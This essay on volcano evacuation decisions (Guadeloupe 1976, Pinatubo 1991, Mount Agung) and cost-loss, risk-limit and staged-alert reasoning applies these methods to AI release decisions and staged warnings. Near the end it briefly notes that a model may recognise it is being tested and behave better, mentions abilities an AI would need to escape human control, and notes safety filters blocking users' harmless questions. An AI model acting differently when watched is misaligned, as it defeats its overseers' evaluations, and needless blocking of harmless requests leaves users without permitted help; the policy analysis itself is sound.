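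On 10 August Tomblin estimated a 25% chance that magma was present and, if it was, a 50% chance of a large eruption. Multiplying these, as in an event tree, gives 12.5%. Two days later some scientists reported that 40% of a sample of new ash was fresh volcanic glass. Glass forms when magma cools very fast, so fresh glass would have meant that new magma was close to the surface.

Brousse, who led the government's scientific commission, arrived on 13 August and agreed with Feuillard and Tomblin that an eruption could be imminent. Officials had already begun moving people out. On 15 August, after the three called the process irreversible, the prefect ordered everyone to leave. About 33,600 people had left since 12 August, and another 40,000 left by nine that evening. Nobody was hurt, and about 2,000 people refused to go. The strongest earthquake of the crisis came the next day, and the prefect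 put the chance that nothing would happen at 1 in 10,000.

The report of fresh glass was wrong. The fragments came from pumice that had erupted around 1530, and the steam explosions had thrown them out again. *Improving crisis decision-making at times of uncertain volcanic unrest (Guadeloupe, 1976)* (Komorowski, Hincks and colleagues, 2015) calls the report a key observation behind the decision to evacuate. The mistake lasted for more than a month. At the end of August scientists reported that glass from magma made up 85% of another sample, and Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States did not report until 19 September that the ash of 8 July contained no fresh glass.

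By then the scientists were quarrelling in public. Tazieff had come back on 29 August and maintained that people could safely return to work by day. Claude Allègre, the new director of IPGP, thought a dangerous eruption was still possible. An explosion on 30 August caught both men at the summit and injured Tazieff. On 6 September Allègre (1976) wrote to Tazieff that he would provisionally take charge of the volcano observatories himself, and in October the institute dismissed Tazieff from the post. The two debated on national television in November.

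The quarrel over La Soufrière did little to clarify the risk. According to Global Chance's *L'affaire de la Soufrière*, nobody seriously debated the quality of the measurements or how a magmatic eruption would have affected the different zones around the volcano. Komorowski, Morin and colleagues (2017), in *Challenges of Volcanic Crises on Small Islands States*, add that officials expected one clear answer from science and had little use for a range of outcomes.

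The authorities relaxed the evacuation in stages. From 6 September they let people into most areas during the day, and then they used a new hazard map to reopen the lower-risk towns. In November an international committee endorsed the August decision, did not rule out either explanation, and recommended that people go home. The evacuation ended on 15 December, four months after the order, although some accounts say it lasted up to six. The last of the 26 steam explosions came on 1 March 1977. They killed no one, and no new magma reached the surface.

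Scientists still disagree about what happened underground. *The 1975–1977 crisis of la Soufrière de Guadeloupe (F.W.I.)* (Feuillard, Allègre and colleagues, 1983) describes a "still-born" magmatic eruption, in which magma moved but did not reach the surface. Other scientists think mineral deposits trapped hot groundwater until the pressure broke the rock. If the 1983 paper is right, the scientists who feared magma in August had good reason to, even though the glass was old.

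### What the evacuation cost

Komorowski and colleagues put the cost at 60% of Guadeloupe's "total annual per capita" GDP in 1976. That wording can't be literal, because 60% of one person's share would be about a thousand dollars. Hincks and colleagues use similar wording but also give a sum, about $342 million, so the percentage can be checked.

The $342 million must have been 60% of the whole island's GDP. That would put GDP at $570 million, or about $1,750 for each of roughly 325,000 inhabitants, which is plausible for 1976. If it was instead 60% of a year's GDP per head for each of 73,000 evacuees, GDP per head would have been about $7,800, higher than in mainland France.

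Even so, the figure is surprisingly high. The evacuees were a little over a fifth of the population. If they had produced nothing for four months, the island would have lost 7 or 8% of a year's output. The rest would have to come from relief, damage to businesses and longer-lasting losses, so the total is best treated as rough. It also excludes livestock and uninsured belongings.

### The 2014 reanalysis

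Hincks and colleagues asked what probability the evidence of 1976 supported. They used a Bayesian network, a diagram that links hidden causes to the signs they produce. Experts estimate how likely each sign would be if magma were rising and if it were not, and the network uses these estimates to calculate the probability of each cause from the observed signs.

The false glass report shows why both estimates matter. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20% chance that magma is rising, and that scientists would report fresh glass in 60% of cases with rising magma and 10% of cases without. A report then raises the chance to 60%. If scientists often mistake old glass for new, and so report fresh glass in 30% of cases without rising magma, the same report raises the chance only to 33%.

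Seven volcanologists, including those who wrote the study, built the network over two days in November 2007. It linked five hidden processes, such as magma rising from the deep reservoir, to ten signs, including the number of earthquakes, ground tilt, sulphur dioxide and fresh glass. The experts answered 62 questions with low, middle and high values. The organisers weighted the experts equally because the group was too small for the performance weights used on Montserrat. They then entered the observations for successive dates and calculated the chances for the following three months, repeating the calculation 10,000 times so that the result reflected the experts' uncertainty.

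Until early July 1976, the chance of a magmatic eruption was almost certainly below 1%. From 9 July, the middle estimate was about 30%. It fell slightly on 13 August, two days before the evacuation order, then peaked at the end of the month. For 31 August, the average estimates were about 50% for no eruption and 40% for a magmatic one. Because that peak came two weeks after the order and takes into account the mistaken glass report, the July and mid-August estimates better reflect the risk the prefect faced.

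The authors conclude that the evacuation was "rational and defensible". Nobody in 1976 had good grounds for certainty either way. Each sign was weak on its own, though shallow earthquakes were the most informative. The signs left a substantial chance of a disaster like Saint-Pierre's. Many scientists also expected the worst explosion to come at or near the start of a magmatic eruption, so waiting for magma to appear could have left too little time to evacuate. Beauducel and Besson say the practical problem was whether clear signs would come early enough to allow the three days needed for a full evacuation.

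The numbers should be treated with caution. The experts knew how the crisis had ended and could not fully put themselves back in 1976. The authors call the exercise "rather perfunctory" and think some of its probabilities may be too high. The network also gave only about a 10% chance of a steam-driven eruption in the next three months, because it took no account of explosions that had just happened. The volcano was already producing one every few weeks. These faults weaken the exact figures more than the conclusion, which requires only that the probability was far from negligible. That probability still has to be weighed against the losses that acting on it would cause.

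### Deriving the cost-loss threshold

Marzocchi and Woo (2007), in *Probabilistic eruption forecasting and the call for an evacuation*, observed that a few individuals usually make the decision to evacuate subjectively, with little quantitative support. They proposed a rule that compares the cost of acting with the loss that acting would prevent.

Suppose protection costs C and works completely, and an unprotected disaster costs L. There are four possible outcomes.

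| | Eruption | No eruption |
|---|---|---|
| Evacuate | C | C |
| Stay | L | 0 |

Evacuating costs C whatever happens. Staying costs L with probability p and nothing otherwise, so its average cost is p × L. Evacuating is therefore cheaper on average when p is greater than C/L, a ratio called the cost-loss threshold.

For an evacuation, C is the number of people moved times the cost of moving each one. L is the number of people moved times the share whose lives the evacuation would save, times the value placed on a life. The number of people cancels out of the ratio C/L, so a town's size does not affect the threshold.

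In an illustrative town of 10,000 people, a three-month evacuation costs $6,000 per person, or $60 million. An eruption would kill 20% of the residents if they stayed, and the authorities value each life at $2 million, so the loss would be $4 billion. Evacuation is justified when the chance of eruption exceeds $60 million divided by $4 billion, or 1.5%. At a 5% chance, the expected loss from staying is $200 million and the town should evacuate, while at 1% it is $40 million and the town should stay. If an eruption would kill only 2% of the residents, the threshold rises to 15%.

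### Thresholds for real volcanoes

Woo (2008), in *Probabilistic criteria for volcano evacuation decisions*, based the probability threshold for evacuating on the share of evacuees whose lives the evacuation would save. He assumed a three-month evacuation, costing a quarter of a year's GDP per head, and valued a life at 25 times annual GDP per head. The cost per evacuee is 1% of the value of a life, so the threshold is 1% divided by the share saved.

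Marzocchi and Woo (2009), in *Principles of volcanic risk metrics*, applied this rule to Vesuvius. They estimated that pyroclastic flows would hit 10 to 20% of the surrounding area and some people would not leave in time, so an evacuation would save about 10% of residents. The threshold is therefore about 10%. At Campi Flegrei, a wide volcanic basin near Naples where nobody can predict which vent will open, they applied the rule to each square kilometre separately. A flow that reaches a square would kill nearly everyone in it, so officials should evacuate any square where the chance of a flow exceeds 1%.

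Wild and colleagues (2023), in *Cost-benefit analysis for evacuation decision-support*, calculated four thresholds for evacuating Auckland, a city built on a volcanic field. The lowest was 0.28%, for a one-month evacuation and an official New Zealand value of life, and the highest was 2.0%, for a three-month evacuation and Woo's lower value of life. Reasonable assumptions can therefore change the threshold about sevenfold.

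When a precaution costs little, even a very low probability of disaster can justify it. In *Stochastic Modeling of Past Volcanic Crises*, Woo (2018) considered Japan's Ontake volcano, which killed at least 58 hikers when it erupted on 27 September 2014 while still at its lowest warning level. He valued a lost day on the mountain at $100 and a life at $10 million. After accounting for how many hours hikers spent there and what share of them an eruption would kill, he found that closing the crater was worthwhile if the daily chance of an eruption exceeded 1 in 4,000, or about 2.3% over three months. He judged the decision finely balanced.

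All these thresholds are far below the confidence scientists usually want before they speak. Marzocchi and Woo point out that a volcanologist may consider a 5% chance of a pyroclastic flow too low to call for an evacuation, while someone living in its path may find it intolerably high.

### Objections and replies

Marzocchi and Woo answer the common objection to putting a price on a life by arguing that governments already do so implicitly. Italy offered families €30,000 to move away from Vesuvius, or about €8,600 a person. A long-term resident's chance of dying in an eruption was about 1%, so Italy was in effect paying about €860,000 for each life it expected to save. The French president's demand for zero deaths amounts to placing an infinite value on life, which would justify emptying the island for any possibility of an eruption, however remote.

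The value placed on a life can decide whether an evacuation is justified. The reported cost on Guadeloupe was about $4,700 for each evacuee. If we assume, as for Vesuvius, that 10% of evacuees would have owed their lives to the evacuation, and value a life at $500,000, the threshold is about 9%, which Tomblin's 12.5% exceeds. If we instead value a life at 25 times Guadeloupe's GDP per head, or about $44,000, the threshold is over 100%, so even a certain eruption would not have justified moving people. That is a good reason not to tie the value of a life to local income, at least where evacuation costs do not fall with income.

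Another objection is that the rule adds up costs without accounting for who pays them. The people of Basse-Terre lost business that never fully came back, partly because the evacuation reinforced an earlier policy of moving banana exports to Pointe-à-Pitre, the economic capital. Marzocchi and Woo separate visitors, who lose little by leaving, from residents, who may lose their livelihoods. They also argue that food or a living allowance lowers the cost to evacuees and so lowers the threshold for evacuating. This holds only if the evacuees' costs alone are counted, because aid makes an evacuation fairer but moves the cost to taxpayers. Wild and colleagues add that the calculation leaves out stress and other harms that are hard to price.

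Some of the objections concern time, since officials can often wait for the next bulletin instead of acting now. Marzocchi and Woo extend the rule to cover this choice. Waiting saves the cost of an unnecessary evacuation if the danger is falling, but leaves more people in its path if it is rising. If the danger is equally likely to rise or fall and the threshold is 10%, officials should order the evacuation at once when a delay would leave an extra 10% of residents unable to get out. Around Naples, where traffic may jam, a delay of a day or two could have that effect.

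Finally, people may disagree about the probability p. This matters less when all the estimates fall on the same side of the threshold. With a threshold of 9%, Tomblin's 12.5% and the reanalysis's 30% both support evacuation. Tazieff, who thought a deadly flow extremely unlikely, would still have disagreed, but the rule would have made clear which figure was in dispute. Officials can also set the threshold before a crisis, and an inquiry can later judge the decision by what officials knew at the time. Woo stresses this because people tend to judge decisions by their outcomes. False alarms also reduce trust. *Probabilistic approach to decision making under uncertainty during volcanic crises* (Sobradelo, Martí and colleagues, 2014) presents a model that includes the costs of both false alarms and failed forecasts.

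### The same rule applied to an AI model

For an AI developer, acting could mean delaying a model, limiting who can use it or shutting it down. C would include the company's lost income and the benefits users go without. L would be the damage the action prevents.

An evacuation protects nearly everyone who leaves, but holding back one AI model may remove only a small part of the total danger, because other companies continue with theirs. The figure to compare with the cost-loss ratio (C/L) is therefore how much the action lowers the probability of disaster, not the overall probability.

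Suppose, for illustration, that holding back a model for a month costs $10 billion and removes one ten-thousandth of the total risk of human extinction. Valuing eight billion lives at $1 million each puts the loss from extinction at $8,000 trillion, so the delay is worth its cost if it lowers the risk by more than about 1 in 800,000. The worried group in Rosenberg and colleagues' study put the risk at 20%, in which case the delay lowers it by 1 in 50,000 and is well worth the money. At the sceptics' estimate of 0.12%, the reduction is only about 1 in 8 million, too small to justify the cost. The two groups would therefore reach opposite decisions even if they agreed on the cost of the delay, the loss from extinction and the share of the risk that the delay removes.

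Counting a larger loss would make them agree, but for a bad reason. If extinction also counts as the loss of future generations, say a thousand times as many people, the threshold falls to 1 in 800 million and even the sceptics should want the delay. By the same reasoning, they should want another delay next month, at almost any cost. As with the president's zero-deaths rule, when L has no upper limit, C/L shrinks towards zero and any chance of catastrophe is enough to justify action.

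The same arithmetic can also support moving quickly. A delay might let a less careful company take the lead, or hold back an AI system that would have helped prevent a different catastrophe. If there is a 1 in 10 million chance that delay causes extinction, that enormous loss counts against delay too. The decision then depends on the difference between two tiny probabilities that nobody can measure, and people can get almost any answer by choosing those probabilities.

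The rule works better for limited harms. People can use earlier cyberattacks to estimate the damage from a large one, and testing can give some evidence of how much a model helps attackers. The probability is still uncertain, but because the loss is limited, an error in the probability has a limited effect on the decision.

### Setting a limit on acceptable risk

Behrens and Özcan avoid this problem for AI by setting a maximum risk in advance instead of comparing risk with cost. They don't have to put a price on a life, and a regulator can require the developer to show that its model stays below the limit.

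The limit can apply to an individual's risk, such as a maximum 1 in 10,000 chance of death from AI per year. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the specialists' 3% from the 2022 forecasting tournament is about 1 in 2,600 a year, and the superforecasters' 0.38% is about 1 in 20,000. The specialists would conclude that AI is already over this limit, and the superforecasters that it is well under. With a limit, people no longer have to agree on C and L, but they still have to agree on p.

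A limit on tolerable risk can also apply to society, using a curve that plots how often accidents kill at least a given number of people. Marzocchi and Woo explain that the simplest criterion is a sloping line on this graph, with risks above it counted as intolerable, but that nobody has a clear basis for choosing exactly where the line goes. They also note that Aspinall first drew these curves for the volcano on Montserrat.

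Risk limits designed for ordinary accidents are of little use for extinction. If society accepts an accident that kills ten or more people once in 100 years, and requires accidents ten times as deadly to be ten times rarer, it would accept one that kills eight billion people about once in 80 billion years, and no test of an AI model could come close to showing that the risk is that low.

### Taking cheap and reversible steps early

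Marzocchi and Woo also apply the rule to preparation. Each step has its own cost and therefore its own threshold, so officials can put emergency services on alert, line up buses or shut down dangerous equipment while the chance of an eruption is still low. Guadeloupe's officials did something similar in July 1976, when they moved patients out of the hospitals after the first explosion while everyone else went home.

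The table applies this to an AI model that might enable a $20 billion cyberattack, using illustrative figures. Each threshold comes from comparing a step's extra cost with the extra loss it prevents, both relative to the step above it.

| Step | Total cost | Share of the loss prevented | Worth taking if the chance of attack exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor use more closely | $5 million | 20% | 0.13% |
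| Release only to vetted users | $50 million | 50% | 0.75% |
| Delay release to find and fix weak points | $500 million | 80% | 7.5% |
| Withdraw the model | $2.5 billion | 95% | 67% |

People who disagree about the danger can often agree on the actions in the top rows. Someone who thinks the chance is 1% and someone who thinks it is 5% would both choose release to vetted users. OpenAI took a limited step of this kind in August 2026 when it partially paused its work on Astra.

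Early steps help only if there is time to take the later ones. On Guadeloupe the later step needed three days. With AI, some later steps may be impossible, because a company cannot withdraw a model after publishing its weights, the numbers that make it work. The decision to publish therefore needs a higher standard of evidence than any other, however much it costs to wait.

### Choosing what holds up across the disagreement

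Under deep uncertainty, decision theorists sometimes look for an action that turns out tolerably across many probabilities rather than the best action for one. A common method is minimax regret. An action's regret in each possible state of the world is its loss minus the loss from the best action in that state. The decision-maker picks the action whose largest regret is smallest, which does not require knowing the probability p.

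Here is an illustration, with losses in arbitrary units.

| Action | Loss if the model is dangerous | Loss if it is harmless | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 100 | 0 | 95 |
| Delay and test | 30 | 10 | 25 |
| Halt for good | 5 | 60 | 60 |

Delay has the smallest maximum regret, so both the worried and the sceptical could accept it as a compromise. But if the losses in the dangerous case are ten times larger, the maximum regret is 950 for releasing, 250 for delaying and still 60 for halting, so halting becomes the best option. The method can be used when experts cannot agree on a probability, but an unlimited loss determines the result whatever the other figures are, as it does with the cost-loss rule. Anyone who uses the method for AI has to decide how large a loss to count, and people who disagree about AI are likely to disagree about that too.

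## How the Pinatubo warning was raised in stages

Between April and June 1991, the scientists at Pinatubo issued a series of warnings, each about as strong as their evidence allowed, instead of waiting until they could justify one large evacuation. As the signs worsened, they widened the area they wanted people to leave. They worked out much of the procedure as they went along. Punongbayan and colleagues, who ran it, later wrote that their warnings and the officials' preparations had been "barely one step ahead of Pinatubo".

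### From "this is a volcano" to "the big one"

In August 1990, after a magnitude 7.8 earthquake elsewhere on Luzon, Aeta residents reported rumbling, ground cracks and a landslide on Pinatubo. A PHIVOLCS team visited and, in the earliest official message, told the provincial governor that volcanic activity was not the cause. When steam explosions followed in April 1991, PHIVOLCS could not say whether an eruption was coming, but it advised everyone within 10 km of the summit to leave. About 5,000 Aeta moved into camps. The scientists had not yet settled on a warning scheme, so they described the volcano as "unstable" in the daily bulletins.

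Their messages then became more specific. They began by explaining what eruptions do and that Pinatubo was a volcano, which many residents did not believe. In late April they added that they did not know whether it would erupt, but that any eruption would be big. On 13 May they announced that magma was causing the unrest. They promised to raise the alert in steps if an eruption approached, and asked people to bear with a false alarm or two. On 23 May they began handing out a map of the areas at risk.

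In June the scientists warned that an eruption could come within two weeks, and then within 24 hours. Large explosions began on 12 June. People might easily have mistaken these for the eruption they had been told to expect, so the scientists kept warning that "the big one is yet to come".

### The five levels

The team had no record of how Pinatubo behaved before earlier eruptions, so they decided they could not promise a prediction. They offered a scale of unrest instead, adapted from schemes for volcanoes in Papua New Guinea, Alaska and California. John Tomblin, who had estimated the odds on Guadeloupe in 1976, devised the Papua New Guinea scheme.

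| Level | Signs | Published meaning |
|---|---|---|
| None | Normal background | No eruption in the foreseeable future |
| 1 | Low-level earthquakes or other unrest | Magma, faults or hot water are causing a disturbance; no eruption imminent |
| 2 | Moderate unrest, with positive evidence of magma | Magma has probably intruded and could eventually erupt |
| 3 | High and increasing unrest: many low-frequency earthquakes, faster ground movement, more gas | If the trend continues, "eruption possible within 2 weeks" |
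| 4 | Intense unrest: continuous rhythmic shaking, many low-frequency earthquakes, or both | "Eruption possible within 24 hours" |
| 5 | Eruption in progress | Eruption in progress |

*People's Response to Eruption Warning*, by Tayag, Insauriga and colleagues, explains that the scientists meant the time limits as reassurances, which covered shorter periods as the alert level rose. At Level 2 the team thought an eruption unlikely in the next two weeks. At Level 3 they no longer thought so, but still considered one unlikely within 24 hours. At Level 4 they could not rule out an eruption at any moment.

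The levels did not include instructions. The team expected civil defence officials and military commanders to decide what to do at each one, and both began writing plans soon after 13 May. PHIVOLCS separately recommended the radius around the summit that people should evacuate.

### Raising the alert in June

On the evening of 3 June the scientists discussed moving from Level 2 to Level 3. They waited because the volcano had been "teasing" them for weeks. They raised the level two days later, after the earthquakes increased and gas emissions suddenly fell. They also had a report of new lava at the surface, which turned out to be false. In the announcement, they said they might have to return to Level 2.

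| Date (1991) | Level | Recommended evacuation radius | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | None yet | 10 km | Aeta families begin moving to camps |
| 13 May | 2 | 10 km | Scientists announce that magma is involved |
| 5 June | 3 | 10 km | About 10,000 Aeta move to camps |
| 7 June | 4 | 20 km, at least on the west side | Lava reaches the surface |
| 9 June | 5 | 20 km on all sides | The number of evacuees reaches about 25,000 |
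| 10 June | 5 | 20 km | About 14,500 people leave Clark Air Base |
| 14 June | 5 | 30 km | Explosions continue as a typhoon approaches |
| 15 June | 5 | 40 km | Climactic eruption |

Tayag and colleagues date the 20 km radius to 7 June, but Punongbayan and colleagues say that the provincial government ordered it on the west side that day and PHIVOLCS extended it to all sides on 9 June.

The move to Level 5 was also based on a mistaken report of a pyroclastic flow. A later flight showed that the observers on the west side had seen a weaker current of ash hugging the ground. Some of the scientists thought the move was premature. The large explosions began three days later, and by then the higher level had persuaded more people to leave.

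At Clark, doctors had already sent away the hospital patients who would be slowest to move. Almost everyone else drove to the American naval base at Subic Bay on 10 June, leaving a small security force and the Philippine command behind. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported 14,635 evacuees. The mayor of neighbouring Angeles City accused the Americans of overreacting and "causing panic". The same day, the scientists moved their observatory 5 km to the far edge of the base for safety, and the move also convinced some doubters.

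PHIVOLCS recommended circular evacuation zones even though its map showed that the danger followed valleys. A regional civil defence director said that a circle drawn with a pencil on a string would be the easiest zone to understand and carry out. Circles were easy to enlarge, but enlarging them brought in many more people. According to Tayag and colleagues, about 41,000 people lived within 20 km of the summit and another 331,000 between 20 and 40 km. PHIVOLCS announced the 40 km radius at eight in the evening, at the height of the eruption. Some people left homes whose roofs then collapsed, so the order probably saved lives. Others would have done better to stay and clear the ash from their roofs, and the extra traffic left too little transport for people in greater danger.

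### How many people moved and how many died

Punongbayan and colleagues say that more than 60,000 people fled before the worst eruptions, and Eos' *Pinatubo 25 Years Later* gives more than 65,000. Newhall's *The 1991 eruption of Pinatubo and its muddy aftermath* gives up to 250,000 evacuees, which probably includes people who left during or after the climactic eruption.

Estimates of deaths from the eruption itself range from about 200 to 400. Punongbayan and colleagues attribute about 180 deaths to roofs that collapsed under ash soaked by the typhoon. The team had warned of ash but treated it more as a nuisance than as a deadly hazard. Newhall adds 400 to 500 deaths from later lahars and about 500 from measles in an evacuation camp. An evacuation can therefore cause deaths as well as expense, which the simple cost-loss rule leaves out. Many evacuees stayed in camps because the eruption had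 destroyed their homes, so a false alarm would probably have led to fewer deaths in camps, though not necessarily none.

The evacuation was still well worth it. USGS's *Benefits of Volcano Monitoring Far Outweigh Costs* (1997) estimates that the forecasts saved between 5,000 and 20,000 lives and at least $250 million in property. Forecasting and evacuation cost about $56 million, including earlier research. Counting only lives, and using the lowest estimate, that is about $11,000 per life saved. The USGS was assessing its own work, but the conclusion would hold even if it had overstated the benefits several times over.

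Some of the success was luck. *FIRE and MUD* notes that the moderate explosions before the climax convinced people who had refused to leave. If the volcano had gone straight to its largest eruption, many of them would still have been at home.

### Saying how bad it would be before knowing whether it would happen

The scientists knew more about the likely size of an eruption than about its probability, and they described the size first. This gave governors and commanders several more weeks to learn what a pyroclastic flow was and to plan for one. If the scientists had waited until they were confident that an eruption was coming, they would not have warned anyone until 6 June, six days before the large explosions.

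On 17 May the team told commanders that there was about a 3% chance of pyroclastic flows reaching Clark, and that this figure could be wrong by a factor of ten either way. The officers considered even this small probability unacceptable. Woo later proposed a rule that would set the threshold for leaving at about 1% in a place where a flow would kill nearly everyone. Under that rule, 3% would favour leaving, but the true figure could have been 0.3%, which would not. Given that uncertainty, it was reasonable to plan at once and leave later.

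The conditional message was risky for the scientists too. In *Volcanic Risk Mitigation that Could Have Been Derailed but Wasn’t*, Newhall writes that if only a small eruption had followed, people would have called the disruption unnecessary and criticised the scientists severely.

### Asking people to accept a false alarm

The team raised the possibility of false alarms in briefings with governors and other decision-makers. They had been nervous about it, partly because of what happened on Guadeloupe. A nun who worked with the Aeta reassured them that her community would gladly accept a warning that came too early and worried more about one that came too late.

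Others were less patient. After an interview on the base's television station on 27 May mentioned a possible false alarm, officials called Newhall "wishy-washy", while some of his colleagues thought he had promised too much. A day after the move to Level 4, there had been no explosion, and journalists and others were complaining that the prediction had been wrong. Either they had not heard the scientists' request or it had not persuaded them.

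Nobody knows how well the agreement would have held after a false alarm, because the volcano erupted. But it gave officials a fair basis for judging a false alarm, since they had heard beforehand that one was possible. Newhall now recommends an explicit "social contract" in which scientists, officials and citizens discuss how much risk they will accept and acknowledge that some alarms will be false and some eruptions missed. Raymundo Punongbayan, the director of PHIVOLCS, had no such protection and could have lost his job over a false alarm, as a Philippine weather forecaster had for a lesser error.

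### Waiting before lowering the level

Earthquakes often die down shortly before an eruption, either because magma near the surface no longer has to break rock or because it has stiffened and paused, so a drop in activity is no reason to relax. The team therefore set waiting periods in advance for lowering the alert level. After activity fell to the next lower level, they would wait one week before lowering the alert from Level 4 to Level 3, and 72 hours before lowering it from Level 3 to Level 2.

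The rule also helps if the magma stalls for good, because scientists can then lower the alert on a known timetable without having to admit that a prediction failed.

The eruption came before the team needed the rule. If activity had dropped on 8 June, when the lava had just appeared, a week's wait would have kept the alert at Level 4 until 15 June, the day of the climactic eruption. In December 1992 PHIVOLCS lengthened both delays to two weeks.

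Even a two-week wait before lowering an alert can be too short. At Mount Agung in Bali, Indonesian authorities raised the alert to its highest level on 22 September 2017, and about 140,000 people left home. Syahbana, Kasbani and colleagues (2019) report in *The 2017–19 activity at Mount Agung in Bali (Indonesia)* that earthquakes declined sharply on 20 October and that officials lowered the alert on 29 October, partly because people had been away for a month. The eruption began on 21 November. PHIVOLCS's original one-week rule would have allowed officials to lower the alert by 27 October, and its two-week rule by 3 November, still 18 days before the eruption.

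When officials at Agung lowered the alert, they shrank the closed area from 12 km to 7.5 km in some directions and from 9 km to 6 km in the others, according to the Cabinet Secretariat of Indonesia's *Mt. Agung Alert Status Lowered* (2017). IDMC (2018), a body that tracks displaced people, counted about 130,000 people in shelters at that point and about 25,000 when the alert was raised again in late November. Leaving the higher alert in place would have kept more than 100,000 people in shelters for another three weeks. Reducing the closed area in steps was a sensible compromise, and the first explosion was small.

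### Giving one office the final say

Scientists worked on both sides of Pinatubo and at PHIVOLCS headquarters near Manila, and they did not always have the same information. Only the director could set the alert level. Punongbayan and colleagues consider this rule essential for any alert-level scheme, although events moved too fast for a serious disagreement to test it.

The Pinatubo hazard maps are a small example of how a warning can go wrong. Provincial officials received a sketch that showed ash falling anywhere around the volcano. National officials and newspapers received a neater version that showed ash only where the usual winds would carry it. The wind blew differently on the days of the eruption, and people outside the marked areas concluded that the map was wrong.

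The director's sole authority also meant that his judgement prevailed. He left out uncertainties when he spoke in public because he believed Filipinos expected scientists to know the answer. Some of the field team were uncomfortable with how much he claimed. He was right about the volcano, but if he had been wrong, the same arrangement would have spread his error just as efficiently.

### What the wording got wrong

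People misunderstood the phrase "possible within 2 weeks" from the start. Many thought the eruption would happen in exactly two weeks. After the scientists explained, people thought it would happen at some point within the two weeks. One military commander took Level 4 to mean that he had 24 hours to evacuate Clark. The scientists had written the scheme in English, and they later concluded that the Pilipino for "might occur" would have been clearer.

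Level 5 had a different fault. The team intended it for large explosive eruptions but left out the words "large explosive". The lava dome that began to grow in June 1991 therefore technically counted as an eruption, although it was hardly dangerous by itself. Large explosions soon followed, so the ambiguity no longer mattered.

In July 1992, a new dome began to grow at Pinatubo. PHIVOLCS raised the alert straight from Level 3 to Level 5 but recommended evacuation only within 10 km, where almost nobody lived. On the night of 15 July, one town's disaster council ordered people between 10 and 20 km away to leave and sent vehicles. Its members remembered that Level 5 had meant a 20 km evacuation the year before, and they wanted to be cautious. A popular radio announcer had also said, wrongly citing PHIVOLCS, that an eruption would come within 72 hours.

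Tayag and colleagues surveyed 130 households in the 10 to 20 km zone and found that 8% had received an evacuation order that PHIVOLCS never recommended. Only about 5% moved anyone out, but some of the women, children and older people who went stayed in evacuation centres for about three months. The alert stayed at Level 5 while the dome grew out of residents' sight. Punongbayan and colleagues think this probably lost them some of the credibility they had earned in 1991.

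PHIVOLCS revised the scheme that December. Dome growth and small explosions now meant Level 4, and Level 5 required pyroclastic flows or an ash column at least 6 km above sea level. The time windows for a possible eruption also changed, from "within 2 weeks" to "days to weeks" and from "within 24 hours" to "hours to days".

The team's main regret was that they had been too cautious, because they feared that premature or exaggerated warnings would damage their credibility. They wished they had worried less about overstating the hazard and more about speeding up preparations. They had planned a test of the communication network for 5 June, postponed it to 8 June and never held it. Their warning proved right, and the scientists on Guadeloupe might have drawn a different lesson. But the Pinatubo team had also reduced the harm a false alarm would do, by warning people that one was possible and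 by keeping a way to lower the alert level.

### What a staged AI warning would say

Suppose a developer is training an AI model that may be able to break into well-defended computer systems without human help. The table pairs the messages at Pinatubo with invented examples of what the developer could say.

| At Pinatubo | For the AI model |
|---|---|
| This is a volcano, and here is what eruptions do | AI models are getting better at breaking into computers, and here is what that could do to a hospital or a power company |
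| We don't know whether it will erupt, but an eruption would be big | We don't know whether our next model can do this alone. If it can, one person could attack thousands of organisations |
| Magma is rising; there may be a false alarm or two | Our tests suggest that it can. We may be wrong, and we will tell you if we are |
| An eruption could come within two weeks | We will not release the model for at least eight weeks. Repair your systems now, because a competitor may not wait |
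| An eruption could come within 24 hours; leave | Someone has stolen the model. Disconnect anything you have not repaired |
| The big one is yet to come | The attacks so far have used only part of what the model can do |

The early messages transfer well to AI, because a developer can explain a possible harm before it knows whether its model could cause it. Messages about timing are harder to transfer, because nobody knows how long before an AI disaster a given sign would appear. A developer that announced a catastrophe as "possible within two weeks" would have little basis for the figure. People would probably misread it too, just as those who repeated Jacob Coxon's warning dropped its "could".

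Unlike a volcanologist, an AI developer can promise a minimum period of notice instead of estimating one, because it decides when to release its own model. The promise would not cover theft of the model or a competitor's release.

Each stage at Pinatubo also gave someone a job to do, such as opening camps or moving patients. The cyberattack example works for the same reason, since organisations can repair their software. Most of the public could do little with a staged warning about losing control of an AI system, so it would have to go to people who can act on it, such as the operators of the data centres where the system runs.

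### Staged announcements in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's warnings about cyberattacks are the closest existing match to the staged Pinatubo warning. In December 2025 the company said that its coming models could reach "High", the level below "Critical" in its safety framework. In February 2026 it treated a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could carry out an attack from start to finish. In August it said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and on 1 September it confirmed that Astra was. The company gave its first three warnings before it was certain, much as PHIVOLCS had.

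Other developers have issued conditional warnings. In May 2025 Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. The same year Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed an early alert line for dangerous cyber ability but had not reached Google's threshold, which suggested that a later model might reach it. Among government-backed reports, the 2026 International AI Safety Report came closest to a conditional warning by listing the abilities AI would need to escape human control.

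These announcements vary in how clearly they describe the potential harm. Anthropic named the weapons and the kind of person who might make them. OpenAI's August statement defined the ability but not the damage it could cause, so an outsider could not tell how bad a "Critical" model would be. The Pinatubo team instead described the damage, which I think is more useful to people who have to prepare.

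Anthropic came closest to announcing a possible false alarm in advance. It called its decision precautionary and provisional, and said it might remove the safeguards if further tests showed the model had not crossed the threshold. But it could do this without anyone's permission, because the burden fell mostly on the company and on users whose harmless questions its filters blocked. Warning hospitals to disconnect their systems would require the kind of agreement that the Pinatubo scientists sought from governors.

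None of these companies announced a waiting period like PHIVOLCS's one week and 72 hours, and cases of a developer publicly lowering a model's danger rating are hard to find. A fixed waiting period may also be the wrong rule for AI, because magma can lose its gas and become less dangerous, while a finished model keeps its abilities and users often find ways to get more out of it. A developer would have better reasons to lower an alert if defenders had fixed the weaknesses the model could exploit, or if new tests showed that the original tests were wrong. Better behaviour in tests would not be enough by itself, because the model may have recognised that it was being tested.

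OpenAI relaxed its precautions when it judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release, but left the rating at Critical. Similarly, PHIVOLCS cut the evacuation radius from 40 km to 20 km on 18 June 1991 but stayed at Level 5. Separating precautions from the danger rating is sensible, provided the public understands that the rating has not changed.

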